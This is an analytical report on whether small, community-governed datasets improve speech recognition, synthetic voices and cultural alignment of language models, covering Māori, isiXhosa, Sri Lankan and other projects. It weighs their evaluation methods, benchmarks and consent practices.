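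The original campaign produced a model that got roughly one word in four wrong, and a later model got one in ten wrong. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that over the same period the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the engineers switched to a newer type of model. The improvement could have come from the extra data, the newer type of model, or both, so it doesn't show that a small dataset is enough.

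The fall from 27 to 10 percent is also only a comparison between Te Hiku's own models. Measuring what community data adds to web-scale training would require fine-tuning Whisper on the same recordings and testing both models on the same speech. The station ruled that out on principle because the result would have depended on audio it believed OpenAI had taken without permission.

Consent is harder to trace for the rest of the training data. Much of the station's audio comes from a broadcast archive that goes back to 1990, and people interviewed in the 1990s can't have agreed then to let their recordings train a speech model. Duncan and colleagues write about permission and guardianship in general but don't describe asking these speakers or their families. The station's claim to the archive is based mainly on its relationship with the five tribes it belongs to.

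### A lower error rate that speakers rejected

Word error rate counts every mistake equally, but speakers mind some mistakes much more than others. Te Hiku learned this when it tried to fix its model, which tended to drop text when a second person began talking in an interview. The station's language specialists built a 60-minute test from radio news segments, which usually had a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers joined recordings of different people end to end to make more training examples of one speaker following another. The new model had a lower word error rate.

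But when the specialists read its transcripts, they found gibberish. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo", but they spell it the standard way. Earlier models had handled this. The new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into "haka mua", a meaningless combination of the words for a dance and "front". That counts as two errors, a wrong word and an added one, so a model that makes this mistake once but recovers three lost words elsewhere still gets a better score.

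Te Hiku refused to release the model because it failed on the accent of the people it was for. The specialists would have accepted another new fault, confusing *ko* and *kua* at the start of sentences, because the sentence was grammatical with either word.

The team suspected that 930 hours of newly added English had caused the model to spell every "h" sound with an "h", as in "happy". They added about 90 hours from the station's crowdsourcing project, which has speakers from many regions, and more than 500 hours of synthetic examples that switch between Māori and English. The fault went away and the word error rate fell again. Because the team added both kinds of data together, the result doesn't show that the 90 hours of community speech alone fixed the fault.

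This is better evidence for the value of community judgment than for the value of community data. Nine of the 11 people on the station's data science project were Indigenous, and the specialists knew the dialect and the recordings. An outside company could have hired a dialect expert to read the transcripts, but it would have had little reason to once the score improved.

### Which test should count

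Te Hiku tests its models on Te Taumata, a benchmark of about ten and a half hours of recordings that its specialists selected and transcribed. One person wrote each transcript and a senior expert reviewed it. The recordings are mostly interviews and conversation, with some speech from community meetings. Elders talk about their upbringing, going to war, and forgotten plants once used for pain. Te Hiku gives most weight to a part called Native Sound, which features four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. It wants its tools to help restore that way of speaking.

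Other developers usually report results on FLEURS, which has the advantage of covering about a hundred languages in the same way. To create it, professional translators translated English Wikipedia sentences into each language, and speakers read the translations aloud. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori portion as they would a student's work and thought it was extremely poor.

The sentences mention Māori people only four times, each time about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. One translator used *taumaha* for heavy traffic, but the word means heavy to carry or bear. Many long-vowel marks are wrong. Two of the four speakers pronounce the language badly, and some misread their lines.

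Misreadings distort the word error rate. In one sentence the teacher really wants (*hiahia*) the students to come along, but the speaker says *haehae*, "to slash". In the fragment that Duncan and colleagues quote, the speaker gets 5 of 15 words wrong. A perfect transcription of that recording would have a word error rate of 33 percent, while a model that output the intended sentence regardless of the audio would have a rate of zero.

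| | FLEURS (Māori) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |

The table makes Te Taumata look more varied than it is in some respects. Its 37 speakers include people speaking New Zealand English or switching between languages, and less than half of the audio is in Māori alone. Native Sound, the most important part, has four speakers, the same number as FLEURS. Longer texts also tend to contain more distinct words. Te Taumata's clearest advantage is that almost none of its sentences are repeats, while FLEURS repeats each one about three times.

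As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing elders, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS has no speech like the elders'. That would explain why the model didn't improve on FLEURS, but not why it got worse. The faults in FLEURS don't fully explain the decline either, because they were the same for the earlier models.

A trade-off seems more likely. The model was specializing in conversation from the far north, and FLEURS consists of long, formal sentences full of foreign place names. Duncan and colleagues report a similar trade-off within their own benchmark, where gains on Native Sound came with slight losses on bilingual speech and on younger people who grew up speaking Māori. They considered those losses acceptable, and for a station that wants to make its elders' recordings accessible, they probably are. Someone who wanted to caption international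 news in Māori might prefer one of the earlier models.

Te Taumata may also overstate how well the station's models perform. The benchmark and much of the training data come from the same archive, and the specialists transcribed both under the same guidelines, such as writing numbers as numerals. A model trained elsewhere could lose points just for following other conventions. Duncan and colleagues don't state whether the test speakers also appear in the training data, where the model could have learned their voices. The Irish models that volunteers fine-tuned also did much better on their own collection than on FLEURS.

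Outsiders can't settle the matter because Te Hiku doesn't release the benchmark. Duncan and colleagues say they made it for their language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty, though they share benchmarks with some others who work on Māori speech recognition. Secrecy helps scientifically by keeping other companies from training on the test, but it also means readers have to take the 10 percent on trust. Te Hiku could keep control of the benchmark and still allow checking by running other developers' models on it, or by letting an independent Māori organization do so.

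The Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound is working with Te Hiku to test how well the station's transcription tool handles other dialects and recording qualities, according to the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024). RNZ, the national public broadcaster, agreed to share archive audio with the station on terms that include a review of how accurately the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. Both checks use recordings that Te Hiku didn't choose, so they could show whether the model works beyond the far north.

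### Ten hours of isiXhosa

The isiXhosa dataset released under the Esethu license is a better test of what a small dataset can do, because Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on it and measured the difference. The model was MMS, a Meta speech model that covers more than 1,000 languages and could already transcribe isiXhosa. They fine-tuned only its adapter, a small set of weights specific to one language. MMS was itself trained on scraped data, which raises a separate question about consent.

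| Model | Word error rate (%) | Character error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMS before fine-tuning | 35.6 | 6.6 |
| After 5 passes through the data | 33.5 | 5.8 |
| After 10 passes | 31.0 | 5.2 |
| After 15 passes | 32.1 | 5.2 |

The character error rate counts wrong, missing and added letters instead of words. It is much lower than the word error rate because isiXhosa uses one word where English uses several. *Ndiyakuthanda*, for example, means "I love you", and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. The transcripts are therefore more readable than a reader would expect from a word error rate of 31 percent.

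Rajab and colleagues used seven hours and 47 minutes of the ten hours for training, all from four speakers. They tested on 40 minutes from two others, so the model couldn't score better by memorizing the test speakers' voices. At the dataset's average pace, 40 minutes is about 2,600 words, and the best model made roughly 120 fewer errors than MMS. With only two people in the test, one unusually clear or unclear speaker could change the result a lot.

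The models could still have scored better on the test because they were trained on similar material. All eight speakers read from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine, so the training and test recordings share a style and probably many official names and phrases. Rajab and colleagues also compared the three fine-tuned models on the test recordings, which slightly favors whichever model happened to suit those recordings. They acknowledge that a model trained on so little data may fit particular speakers or rooms too closely. The worse word error rate after 15 passes may be a sign of that.

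The improvement is probably real, since all three fine-tuned models beat the original. It shows that a few hours of careful recordings can help a model that already has some ability in the language, but not that community governance improved the recordings. To test that, Rajab and colleagues could have fine-tuned a second model on eight of the roughly 61 hours of public speech data that already existed for the language, then compared the two models.

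The speakers also had little say in what the dataset contains. They read text that a government magazine had published, and the makers gave feedback on sample recordings and asked them to read numbers in isiXhosa, because some had switched to English. The makers paid them a market rate. The speakers had applied to take part, so their consent is clearer than it is for Te Hiku's old broadcasts.

### Whether the dataset grew

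In *A Global First*, Shikwambane (2025) announced the *Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)* for Lelapa AI in April 2025 and said license fees would fund future data collection. A year later, the dataset's page still listed 395 recordings and 10 hours. It did not show the projected growth to 893 hours, though Lelapa may have collected fees or recordings that it hasn't made public.

Grants have paid for far more African speech data than license fees have. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reports that a team used $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation to build African Next Voices, which was released in late 2025 and has 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, including Kikuyu, Dholuo, Hausa and Yoruba. If the grant covered the whole cost, the speech cost about $240 an hour. In February 2026 Google launched WAXAL, an open dataset covering 21 African languages.

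The South African part of African Next Voices, *Swivuriso*, aimed for more than 3,000 hours in seven languages, including 500 hours of isiXhosa, 50 times as much as the Esethu dataset. As of an early version, its makers had released 47 percent of the planned isiZulu recordings but none in isiXhosa. The recordings mix scripted and unscripted speech, which should suit everyday conversation better than magazine articles read aloud.

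*Swivuriso* describes its collection methods as ethical and community-centered, which suggests that contributors consented but doesn't specify which uses they accepted. A collection of this size also weakens the practical case for small datasets in the larger African languages, because a developer who can get hundreds of hours of isiXhosa has little need to rely on ten. For languages with a few thousand speakers, a collection this large may never exist.

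### One speaker's voice

A synthetic voice needs less data than a transcription model because it has to imitate only one person. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes the first synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. Kingsley Eng, a master's student supervised by the Māori computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, built it. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language mentor, agreed to be the voice and was paid for the work. Eng used seven hours and 45 minutes of recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

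He made up for the shortage partly by supplying pronunciation rules. He first gave the software plain spelling, then converted the text into symbols for sounds, using an existing set of Māori rules that he and Keegan improved. The second method worked far better because the model no longer had to learn from the recordings that "wh" usually sounds like "f". Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist, also provided a list of sentences and rare words for Katipa to read. Eight hours of recordings chosen to cover a language's sounds can be more useful than eight hours of unselected archive audio.

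The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 percent. For a synthetic voice, this normally means that a speech recognizer transcribes the output and the transcript is compared with the original text. The figure therefore includes the recognizer's own mistakes, and it can miss some of the voice's mistakes because a recognizer can use context to correct them. In Māori, *keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means to creak. In a sentence about baking, a recognizer might write *keke* even if the voice had said *kēkē*.

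In a more direct test, 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one and were right 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. That result would be expected if they could hear the difference in 30 percent of cases and guessed in the rest. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, who would have found the task easier than strangers would. A professional evaluator also rated the voice for naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness while Eng was developing it.

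This project has the clearest consent of any described here, because a single named speaker, Katipa, knew what she was recording and why. But Keegan doesn't think the decision about how to use her voice is hers alone. He believes the voice came down to her from her ancestors, so he has been discussing guardianship with her three tribes instead of releasing the model. Google gave the project money without asking for a share in it.

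Dialect also matters to the comparison with web-scale models. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori in the standardized form that schools teach, and Keegan accepts that the big companies' models work well, so scraped data does not fail for Māori in general. The case for community data is stronger for features that the standard language leaves out, such as the Waikato-Maniapoto accent or a far northern elder's "h".

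### From transcripts to norms

Small text models have so far shown similarly narrow skills. Lombard, Buys and Meyer built MzansiLM, a small language model trained from scratch on text in South African languages. After fine-tuning, it scored 78.5 percent on sorting isiXhosa news by topic, and it turned structured data into isiXhosa sentences about as well as some models more than ten times its size. But *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that models of this type, including much larger ones, did little better than guessing on reasoning tasks when given only a few examples in the prompt. Skill at sorting news may therefore not extend to tasks such as advising a visitor on how to behave at a funeral.

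None of these projects tested values. If an elder describes a plant that eases pain, a transcription model is scored on whether it writes down every word correctly. The score doesn't depend on whether the remedy works or whether the elder wants a stranger to know about it.

The communities' values shaped the tools. Te Hiku prioritized elders' speech over younger people's and held back a model even though its error rate had improved. But people made those choices, and their only effect on the finished model is that it tends to transcribe some voices better than others. It cannot answer a question about custom, such as whether a guest should speak before the oldest host, because it only transcribes speech.

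Speech tools could still help with norms indirectly, by turning recordings into text. Te Taumata has about 8,500 words per hour. At that rate, 5,000 hours of audio would yield about 42 million words, though part of Te Hiku's training audio is English. Yu and colleagues used roughly that much Tswana text for continued pretraining. The transcripts would also differ in kind from Wikipedia or the Bible, and elders' stories might supply the exceptions that a short list of rules would miss.

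Keegan hopes to build language models for individual tribes, each trained on its own people's speech. At Te Hiku's current accuracy, about one word in ten would be wrong in transcripts of that speech, so speakers would have to make many corrections. The tribes would also need to decide whether an interview recorded for the radio may be used to train a chatbot. No one has yet trained a model on an archive like this and asked the community whether the model gives good advice.

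## Whether preference data from native speakers changes cultural answers

Testing whether community data changes what a model says about customs requires people from the culture to judge its answers. In the most thorough test of this kind, researchers tuned small models on CARE, a preference dataset of native speakers' ratings of answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Chinese, Arabic and Japanese all have plenty of text online, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what such data would do for a community of a few thousand people.

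### How native speakers built the dataset

Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions and 31,700 rated answers. They took most of the questions from open datasets and discarded any that weren't about culture, which left only 457 of the 14,210 questions in the largest Arabic source. Few of the remaining questions covered social norms or everyday common sense, so native speakers wrote about 650 more. They looked for ideas in social media posts about culture shock, where people describe customs that surprised them abroad. One question asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

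Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10. Nine other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with the first group's in each language. The raters were therefore consistent. However, the researchers had left out the most controversial topics, and people who agree with each other may still not represent a whole culture.

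Native speakers chose the preferred answer in each training pair, but models had written most of the answers. The preferred answer may often have come from a large model such as GPT-4o, in which case the smaller model was partly learning from the larger one.

The researchers set aside 150 questions per culture for testing. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference answer. Its grades correlated with native speakers' grades at 0.93, so it was a reasonable substitute for them on this kind of question.

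### What preference tuning changed

The table shows average scores before and after preference tuning with DPO. The four smaller models had already gone through instruction tuning.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
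| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |
| GPT-4o, without this tuning | 8.73 | 8.05 | 8.27 |

Every overall score rose, a few only slightly. Answers about social norms improved in all 12 cases, by about 0.4 points on average, while answers about specific things, such as foods, got worse in three. That fits the skeptics' argument that fine-tuning brings out behavior more easily than it adds facts. But each category had only 30 test questions per culture, so small changes may be due to chance.

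GPT-4o beat every tuned model by more than a point. It was also the judge, which may have raised its scores, but DeepSeek-V3 scored even higher on Chinese and Japanese culture (9.16 and 8.45). Both models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

Any preference data might have raised the scores, so Guo and colleagues also tuned the models on three general-purpose datasets. CARE, the dataset of native speakers' ratings, gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. In the other two, a general-purpose dataset did slightly better. On Arab culture, Llama scored 3.88 with UltraFeedback and 3.87 with CARE. On Chinese culture, Mistral scored 3.69 with HelpSteer3 and 3.61 with CARE.

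The researchers emphasize that the general datasets had 3 to 17 times as many pairs as the CARE preference dataset, which is true of most of the Arabic and Japanese ones. But the Chinese ones had 1,100 to 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 training questions in CARE, so the Chinese comparison mainly tests content rather than size. HelpSteer3 is the fairest comparison in Chinese, because people judged its answers and the answers weren't translated from English. Tuning on it lowered the scores of Gemma, Qwen and Llama on Chinese culture, while tuning on CARE raised all three. Human judgments in the right language were apparently not enough to improve cultural answers unless the questions were about culture.

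This advantage may be exaggerated, because the training and test questions came from the same collection. On two outside tests of cultural knowledge, the tuned models still improved in most cases, though not on the Arabic part of one test.

A comparison with a method called MAPO gives a better idea of what the native speakers contributed. In MAPO, each model wrote its own answers, and a small translation model, rather than people, scored them. Averaged over the 12 combinations, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points and the native speakers' ratings raised them by 0.38, so about 70 percent of the gain was available without native judgment. The two methods also ranked different answers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the native speakers' ratings.

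Some of the gain may come from practice in the language rather than knowledge of the culture. When the researchers tuned Llama on Chinese-language pairs about other cultures, its score on Chinese culture rose from 3.78 to 4.69. Adding pairs about Chinese culture raised it only to 4.87. Pairs about the local culture mattered more in Arabic, where they raised the score from 2.98 to 3.50.

Prompting sometimes worked as well as preference tuning. The researchers asked the original models to reason step by step or to play the part of a native of the country. The better prompt beat tuning in 5 of the 12 combinations, and Qwen scored 7.94 on Chinese culture with the role-play prompt. Combining tuning with the role-play prompt beat either alone in 7 of the 12.

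None of these comparisons tested consent, since the same ratings would have had the same effect on any other terms.

### Imitating answers or choosing between them

Guo and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the answers that people had written. This lowered 7 of the 12 scores. Qwen's score on Chinese culture fell from 7.28 to 5.40, and Gemma's score on Japanese culture fell from 5.09 to 3.49. They conclude that human preferences are more useful than example answers alone.

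That would be disappointing for communities that would rather write their own answers than rate a model's. But the training settings may partly explain the result. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's weights, was at least 14 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for preference tuning. Developers often use a lower rate for preference tuning, but larger updates risk undoing more of the model's earlier training.

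*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The team built ArabPref, which has 31,060 training pairs in English and Arabic about customs in 22 countries. Google's Gemini wrote the pairs from sources such as travel blogs and embassy advice, and native speakers checked the test questions. The team tuned three models on ArabPref, the CARE preference dataset or both, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5.

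Supervised fine-tuning on both datasets gave all three models their best English averages. It was also the best method in Arabic for Jais, a model designed for Arabic, raising its average from 3.54 to 4.43. But it lowered Qwen's Arabic average from 3.98 to 3.57. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently teach a model about customs, but the result depends heavily on the starting model.

The study also independently tests the CARE preference dataset. Preference tuning on CARE raised the Arabic grade for cultural appropriateness from 3.89 to 4.21 for Qwen and from 3.13 to 3.24 for Llama, but lowered it from 3.40 to 3.36 for Jais. The same method with ArabPref produced a higher grade than CARE for Llama (3.49) and a much higher one for Jais (4.24), but a lower one for Qwen (4.01). Neither the small set of human ratings nor the large set of machine-written pairs was consistently better. Claude Sonnet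 4, a larger model, scored 4.87 without this tuning.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Guo and colleagues' results don't support their claim that models with more cultural awareness to begin with gain more from preference tuning. Llama was one of the two weakest models in every language, yet it gained the most in all three. On Chinese culture it gained 1.10 points, compared with 0.33 for Qwen, the strongest model. Qwen had less room to improve, but Llama also closed more of its gap to a perfect score (18 percent, compared with 12 percent for Qwen).

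The main support for the claim is that Mistral, the other weak model, barely improved. But Mistral had started only a quarter of a point below Llama on Chinese culture. On questions about specific Chinese things, the two started almost level, at 3.14 for Llama and 3.03 for Mistral. Llama then rose to 3.86 and Mistral fell to 2.43, a difference that their starting scores can't explain.

A more modest claim is that a model needs some minimum grasp of a language before ratings can help it. The Japanese results allow a partial test of this, because the researchers compared each original model with its Swallow version, which other developers had trained further on Japanese text and then instruction-tuned in Japanese.

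| Model | Original | Preference tuning only | Japanese training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Preference tuning alone added 0.48 points to Llama's score. Japanese training alone added 3.06, and preference tuning afterward added another 0.32. Japanese training therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the total 3.38-point gain, but the table doesn't separate the effects of its two parts, continued pretraining and instruction tuning.

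Mistral's results fit the idea of a minimum, since preference tuning added 0.01 points before the Japanese training and 0.40 after it. Llama and Gemma, however, gained a little less from preference tuning after the Japanese training than before it.

With both steps, the small Llama model outscored the original 70-billion-weight version (5.82). But the large model reached 7.30 with Japanese training alone. That is discouraging for a community with little text, which could produce a few hundred rated questions but not a large corpus for continued pretraining.

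### What native speakers know without looking it up

Native speakers said they could immediately answer 96 percent of the Chinese questions about social norms, 100 percent of the Arabic ones and 87 percent of the Japanese ones. The researchers then searched Google for each question, had GPT-4o grade the text of the top ten pages, and kept the best grade. For social norms, the best grades averaged 2.69 out of 10 in Chinese, 2.31 in Arabic and 2.63 in Japanese.

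This is good evidence that local people know things that are hard to find online. Guo and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. In support of this, searches in English found better answers about norms and common sense than searches in the local language, perhaps because foreigners are the ones who need to ask.

Information that is hard to find on the web may still be in a model's training data. Web pages often discuss a subject without answering the exact question, which lowers their grades, but a large model can combine hints from thousands of pages, which a search for a single good page can't do. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.72 and 9.03 on Chinese norms, so their training data probably contained much of the relevant information. For a small people, there may be too few hints to combine.

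Native speakers also had gaps, knowing only 20 percent of the answers about language, proverbs and slang in Arabic and 23 percent in Japanese. A project could ask almost any adult about table manners, but it would need people with special knowledge to answer questions about proverbs.

### Text by a community and text about it

Members of a group can write training text as well as rate a model's answers. In *Towards WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2022) predicted that a model trained on text by queer people would show less bias against them than a model trained on news stories about them. The same team tested this on 16 small models in *WinoQueer* (2023).

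The researchers first asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them, and turned the answers into 45,540 sentence pairs. Both sentences in a pair made the same hostile claim, such as that a group is sinful, but one was about queer people and the other about straight or cisgender people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives a higher probability to the sentence about queer people, so 50 is neutral. They then trained each model further on about 4.1 million sentences of US news, and separately on about the same number from tweets.

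Training on the community's own tweets brought models only slightly closer to a score of 50, on average, than training on the news. The average distance from 50 was 16.5 points before training, 9.2 after the news and 7.5 after the tweets. The gap in average scores was larger because scores above and below 50 offset each other. The average fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. Half of the models trained on tweets ended below 50, meaning that they had become more likely to apply the hostile claims to straight or cisgender people.

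WinoQueer is unusual because it changes who wrote the text while keeping the amount of text almost the same. It is still an imperfect test of authorship, because tweets also differ from news in style. The researchers found the tweets by searching for hashtags about LGBTQ+ events and anti-trans bills, so people outside the community probably wrote some of them. The improvements were also smaller for nonbinary and asexual people than for the LGBTQ+ community in general.

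The training text was neither small nor collected with consent. The 295 respondents agreed to take part, but the researchers used their answers only for the test. They collected the tweets under Twitter's terms of service, without asking the people who wrote them. If the tweets did help more than the news, the study is evidence that a community's writing can be useful even when it is scraped without consent.

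### From 205 respondents to 150,000 examples

A small group can also supply the values and have a language model write the examples. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values. They kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and patriotism. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini sorted Sri Lankan news stories by value and turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios (about 730 per respondent), each with an explanation of how it supported a value. Google Translate then produced the Sinhala versions.

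The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen base model on 120,000 of the scenarios and 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. They tested it on 1,000 questions in each language about which of two statements was justifiable. Its accuracy rose from 61 to 86 percent. Part of this gain came from format, because the base model gave no usable answer 18 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one always gave one. Among usable answers, accuracy rose from about 75 to 86 percent. The general Sinhala examples may explain some of the remaining gain, but the researchers did not train a model on those examples alone to check.

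The accuracy of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model not optimized for Sinhala, fell from 73 to 57 percent after similar training. Muthugala and colleagues blame the training recipe and point out that the model became good at writing explanations, which the scenarios had taught it to do. Learning to explain why an action is hospitable may not teach a model to choose the correct statement.

Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, got 95 percent right without any of this training. Many of the 40 values, such as health and determination, are common far outside Sri Lanka, so a large model would have learned about them from other sources. Each scenario also supports a value, so the model isn't trained on difficult cases, such as when hospitality conflicts with modesty.

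The survey respondents gave informed consent, but the scenarios came from mined news stories. The team didn't publish the original articles, to respect privacy and copyright. A community that liked this method could use its own stories instead of news and have members correct the machine-generated scenarios before training.

### Teaching a model to judge

Many developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use it to judge far more answers than people could. Any mistakes the reward model makes about a culture can spread to the models trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the most appropriate of four answers in ten cultures. The reward models did consistently well on safety and worst on values.

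The team then edited the answers to see what the reward models were responding to. They changed a key cultural fact in some answers, and in others they reworded a sentence, switched the language or removed an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models reacted mostly to the changed facts, while weaker ones reacted more to the superficial edits. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model might learn to mention Japan often instead of learning what Japanese people do.

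To improve on this, the team trained a reward model to write down its criteria before choosing. The training data included the CARE preference dataset, HelpSteer3 and the team's own examples. The resulting 7-billion-weight model chose correctly 78.8 percent of the time in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, compared with 62.6 percent for the model it was based on. When the team retrained an existing competing model on the same data, its accuracy rose from 54.6 to 75.5 percent. The data therefore seems to have mattered more than the new method, though nobody measured how much of the improvement came from the native speakers' ratings.

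A reward model can improve on average and still fail on the questions where a culture is most distinctive. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on ratings from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and New Zealand. Ordinary training raised average accuracy from 58.6 to 62.1 percent. But when a country's raters had disagreed with the general-purpose reward model, the newly trained model agreed with the raters only 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

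Training only on those disagreements raised that figure to 63 percent but lowered average accuracy to 47 percent. The researchers got a better balance by training on the disagreements but giving less weight to the largest ones, which kept average accuracy at 62.7 percent and agreed with the raters on 41 percent of the disputed pairs. They didn't aim for 100 percent because some disagreements are rating errors or extreme opinions. However, a model that has never encountered a real but unusual custom can treat it as a rating error.

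### Making 500 ratings go further

If ratings are scarce, a model may be able to extend them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start with about 500 pairs of answers that people have judged. They run each answer through a language model and record its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. They then train a probe, a very simple classifier, to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones:

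$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for an answer, $w$ and $b$ are the list of weights and the constant that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result is the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer. The probe scores both answers in each of up to 50,000 unjudged pairs, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the winner. Ordinary preference tuning then uses all of these pairs.

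On a general English dataset, the probe method worked better than tuning directly on the 500 judged pairs for four of five models. For the largest model, graders preferred the probe's version in 47 percent of comparisons and the directly tuned version in 29 percent, with the rest tied. Direct tuning usually caught up with 1,000 to 2,500 human judgments. The probe method could therefore save a community's few volunteers from judging several hundred to 2,000 more pairs.

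The probe's labels are often wrong. They matched people's judgments on only about 60 percent of that dataset, although people agreed with each other only about 63 percent of the time. With DPO, 500 judgments extended with the probe's labels usually gave worse results than 50,000 real ones. A related method called IPO was less affected by the errors.

Galatolo and Beloucif also found that preferred and rejected answers produced clearly different activations in base models, even for the varied preferences of people in different countries and age groups. In models with instruction and preference tuning, that difference was much smaller or absent for these groups. This suggests that a developer's tuning can make a minority's preferences harder to recover, so a community might do better to start from a base model than from a finished assistant.

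The only test on a specific group used ratings by people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight settings, the probe method with 500 of these ratings produced answers closer to the ones the group had preferred than direct tuning on all the ratings did. The researchers measured closeness with an automatic text comparison and didn't ask young Africans to judge the answers. They also warn that if the first 500 ratings come from a community's most accessible or vocal members, the probe will copy those members' biases across the whole dataset.

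## Who speaks for the community

Two people rated most of the answers about Chinese culture in the CARE preference dataset. A small dataset usually has few contributors, and a model trained on it learns what those contributors believe, or what they think others in their community believe. Other members of the community may disagree.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about basic values, such as conformity and independence. On their scale, people of different ages, sexes, regions or ethnic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, and people in different countries by 0.354. The values in a dataset written by young city dwellers could therefore be nearly as far from their grandparents' values as from those of a neighboring country.

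The researchers also asked people to answer questions about specific situations, once for themselves and once according to what their community expects. The answers were similar but not the same. Language models playing members of a culture mostly gave answers closer to what people thought their community expected than to people's own values. A project that asks "What do people here do?" may therefore record norms that community members no longer follow. If it asks "What would you do?", it gets individual opinions and must decide how to combine them.

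### A group split 60 to 40

Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem if training then discards the less common answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models, all already tuned to follow instructions, on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then described other respondents by country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status, and had the models choose the answer each person would give. They scored the results with two measures:

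$$\text{Alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[S(M(q,p),\,H(q,p))\big] \qquad \text{Diversity} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - S(M(q,p_i),\,M(q,p_j))\big]$$

$M(q,p)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ when it plays person $p$, and $H(q,p)$ is the real person's answer. $S$ is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ, with partial credit for nearby points on a scale. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Alignment compares the model's answers with people's answers. Diversity compares the model's answers for two people, $p_i$ and $p_j$, from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

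The measures can conflict. Suppose two communities each split 60 to 40 in favor of letting a guest speak before the oldest host.

| Model | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each person's answer | 100 | 48 |
| Answers yes at random 60 percent of the time | 52 | 48 |
| Always answers yes | 60 | 0 |

If two communities each split 60/40 on a question, with the same majority answer, a person from one will disagree with a person from the other 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). A model that answers at random in the same 60/40 proportion matches a randomly chosen member 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority answer matches 60 percent of members but is wrong about everyone in the minority.

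The diversity measure can also miss this loss, because it only detects whether communities have become alike. Suppose the second community split 60 to 40 against letting the guest speak. A model that gave each community's majority answer would score 100 for diversity, compared with 52 for the people themselves, even though its answers would leave out the 40 percent of the second community who would let the guest speak.

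In the experiment, fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity scores, which had ranged from 17 to 32, fell below 11 in every case, while real people scored 37.9. The tuned models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. Nine of the 12 tuned versions picked the most common human answer more often than people did.

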